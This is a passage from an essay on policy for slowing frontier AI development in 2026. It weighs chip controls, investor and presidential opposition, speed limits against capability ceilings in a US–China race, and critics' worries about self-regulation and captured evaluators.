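An agreement to slow down can also fail if someone who never signed it keeps developing AI. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that chips are the "key point of intervention". He argued that if nobody in the world could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace. He thought company heads wanted an intervention to defuse the race but generally didn't believe one was possible, and he thought they were mistaken.

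Chips are practical to regulate because a few companies make nearly all of the best ones, and they are easier to count than ideas. Regulators could require chipmakers to record who buys each chip, and could limit how many any developer has in one place. These rules would restrain companies and countries that didn't want to cooperate, and would help evaluators find hidden projects. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a similar inspection of computing power in 2023.

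Chip controls work slowly because developers already own enormous numbers of chips and keep finding ways to get more from each one. If a government froze the supply and methods became twice as efficient every year, a developer could still do four times as much with the same chips after two years. The limits would have to tighten as methods improved.

Nvidia, the dominant chipmaker, would also have to accept lower sales or lose a political fight. It signed the White House accord, but Parekh reports that its head, Jensen Huang, disagreed when other industry leaders endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Huang may sincerely think that pacing is a mistake, but his company also sells more chips if developers hurry.

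### Shareholders and the president

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) shows the company's advertisements filling Times Square that day. Basu reports that a leaked draft of its prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy the shares presumably expect the company to keep growing, and may object if it slows down.

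Anthropic's investors haven't objected so far. The company's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the six-week delay. On the morning of the announcement they rose by about 8%, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have thought that six weeks wouldn't matter, or liked other parts of the news. But the rise doesn't fit the common assumption that a company's shares will fall if it shows restraint. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit.

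OpenAI has put off its own listing, but Basu reports that it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors also want a return, although they can't sell their shares on the day OpenAI announces a pause.

Investors would probably worry less about a joint slowdown than about one company slowing down alone. If every developer delays its next model by six months, customers have no newer model to switch to, so each company can go on selling what it has. Companies might also save money on training. But those whose valuations depend on reaching superintelligence soon would still lose value, so valuations may be a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than expenses.

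The president's opposition is more immediate. Parekh writes that Altman, Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours of Amodei's September essay, and that Washington then called the fears a hoax. Trump's view matters even if Congress disagrees with him, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The accord may be about as much as he will accept. But its text allows that laws might eventually make sense, and since Trump has already accepted auditors, a serious incident could persuade him to accept limits as well.

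Whether AI will be built anyway also depends partly on Trump. The July statement said that competitive pressure stopped its signers from slowing down alone, and it asked the American government to help. If the government refuses, the race continues partly because an official with the power to slow it chose not to.

### A speed limit or a ceiling

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down such cooperation, a week after the two countries announced their hotline. Even a willing president would have to decide what to offer China, and the two kinds of limit in the American proposals would affect China very differently.

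Suppose America has reached 100 on some scale of capability and China 90, and both gain 2 points a month. China is five months behind. If both agree to a speed limit of 1 point a month, China stays 10 points behind but needs ten months to reach America's present level. If they instead agree to stop at 104, America gets there in two months and China in seven, after which they are equal.

A speed limit favours whoever is ahead by preserving their lead, while a ceiling lets those behind catch up. Amodei's waiting period is a speed limit, and the evolving limits that Altman and Brockman want are a series of ceilings. The difference matters little between OpenAI and Anthropic because they are nearly level. America would probably insist on a speed limit and China on a ceiling. An agreement might have to combine them, for instance by letting China catch up part of the way.

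Amodei compared his proposed speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and preserved "each country's deterrent". The comparison is encouraging, since those rivals distrusted each other at least as much as today's do. But nobody knows whether the second-best AI would deter anyone, as a smaller nuclear arsenal does. A limit on AI would also require each country to let the other learn what its data centres are doing. Inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets, and both governments would have to decide that the limit was worth that risk.

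### Critics of pacing

Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On Amodei's assumptions, a critic would be right to say that slowing AI kills people.

About ten million people a year die of cancer. If a year's slowdown delayed a cure by a year, up to ten million more people could die, and delays to other cures would add to that. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by an eighth of a percentage point would save ten million lives in expectation. A year's slowdown that cut the risk by more than that would therefore save more lives than the delay in curing cancer would lose, even without counting future generations. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who thinks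 the danger is a hoax will count only the harm to patients, and someone who thinks developers would waste the extra time should also oppose a slowdown.

Other critics worry that America could lose its lead in AI. Their argument is much stronger against a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose than against a two-week wait, because the ban would bind American companies whatever China did. Amodei's outline keeps export controls on China to address this concern.

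Karpf criticizes pacing from the opposite side. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he will revise them whenever they get in the company's way. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Above all, he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as Anthropic's employees, he argues, the money would come from people invested in the company.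 He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority that METR, the evaluator Amodei names, has over it.

Karpf wrote this in September, and the November outline answers part of it. Amodei now wants a law that requires evaluators and gives testers the power to block training. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, whereas an industry trying to escape regulation would normally want Congress to overrule the states. But until a law passes, Anthropic's evaluators have access only because the company allows it. The accord has the same weakness, because the companies choose their own auditors. Government powers are not enough by themselves either, since official supervisors already worked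 inside the big American banks before the 2008 crisis.

### Limits that companies write for themselves

Winner would probably have worried about these proposals partly because they come late. On his account, a technology is easy to refuse before people choose it and increasingly hard to refuse once they have built what it needs. OpenAI could have agreed to a speed limit in 2015 without breaking any contracts, but each month of discussion now makes an eventual agreement harder to accept. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a month on data centres that it uses only for training. A six-month halt would waste $6 billion, or $18 billion if the company tripled its data centres first.

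Slowing down costs companies less than halting, because they can use spare chips to serve customers. This helps explain why developers who still call a halt infeasible are willing to discuss a slowdown. But Winner's argument is a reason to agree on ways to enforce restraint, such as inspectors and records of chip sales, before anyone is sure they will be needed. The July statement called for much the same thing.

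People know least about a technology when it is easiest to restrain. Amodei argued in June that rules were hard to design before AI's effects were visible, and in his September essay he said that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. Winner would probably have agreed that some effects are hard to foresee, but he thought that people could foresee many others and preferred not to look. OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever already had several of the dangers that companies now cite in mind when they proposed an international inspection agency in 2023. Building that agency wouldn't have required knowing how a model would behave in 2026.

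Winner would also worry that regulated companies often come to control their regulators. The companies that signed the accord are to meet regularly to set the standards it refers to. OpenAI proposed the measure of capability, and Anthropic has criticised it. Every company has an interest in rules that it already follows and its rivals don't. If compliance cost $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 20%. Amodei would apply his law only at or near the frontier, which spares small companies, but the cost would still discourage newcomers from trying to reach the frontier.

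Developers can reply that only insiders know enough to write the limits. Few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model, and a legislator who didn't know about reinforcement learning might have adopted perplexity as the sole measure and left the largest loophole open. The objections became public only when Kaplan, a competitor with scores of his own to compare, raised them. Electricity companies in Winner's account likewise knew the most about the shortage, which made their evidence useful, but it was dangerous to let them decide the matter.

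That reply supports consulting the companies, but it doesn't follow that they should decide. Deciding how much risk the public should bear doesn't take the technical skill needed to judge how capable a model is. Some rules also need little inside knowledge. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability leaves each company to work out its own precautions and makes it pay if they fail. Liability works for harms such as fraud or a hacked hospital, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so limits on dangerous models would still be necessary.

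A government could set those limits itself, based on measurements that every company must publish and government inspectors check. It could charge the companies for the inspectors' salaries and bar inspectors from working for those companies for several years after they leave the job. It would then have to persuade people who could earn $400,000 at Anthropic to become inspectors.
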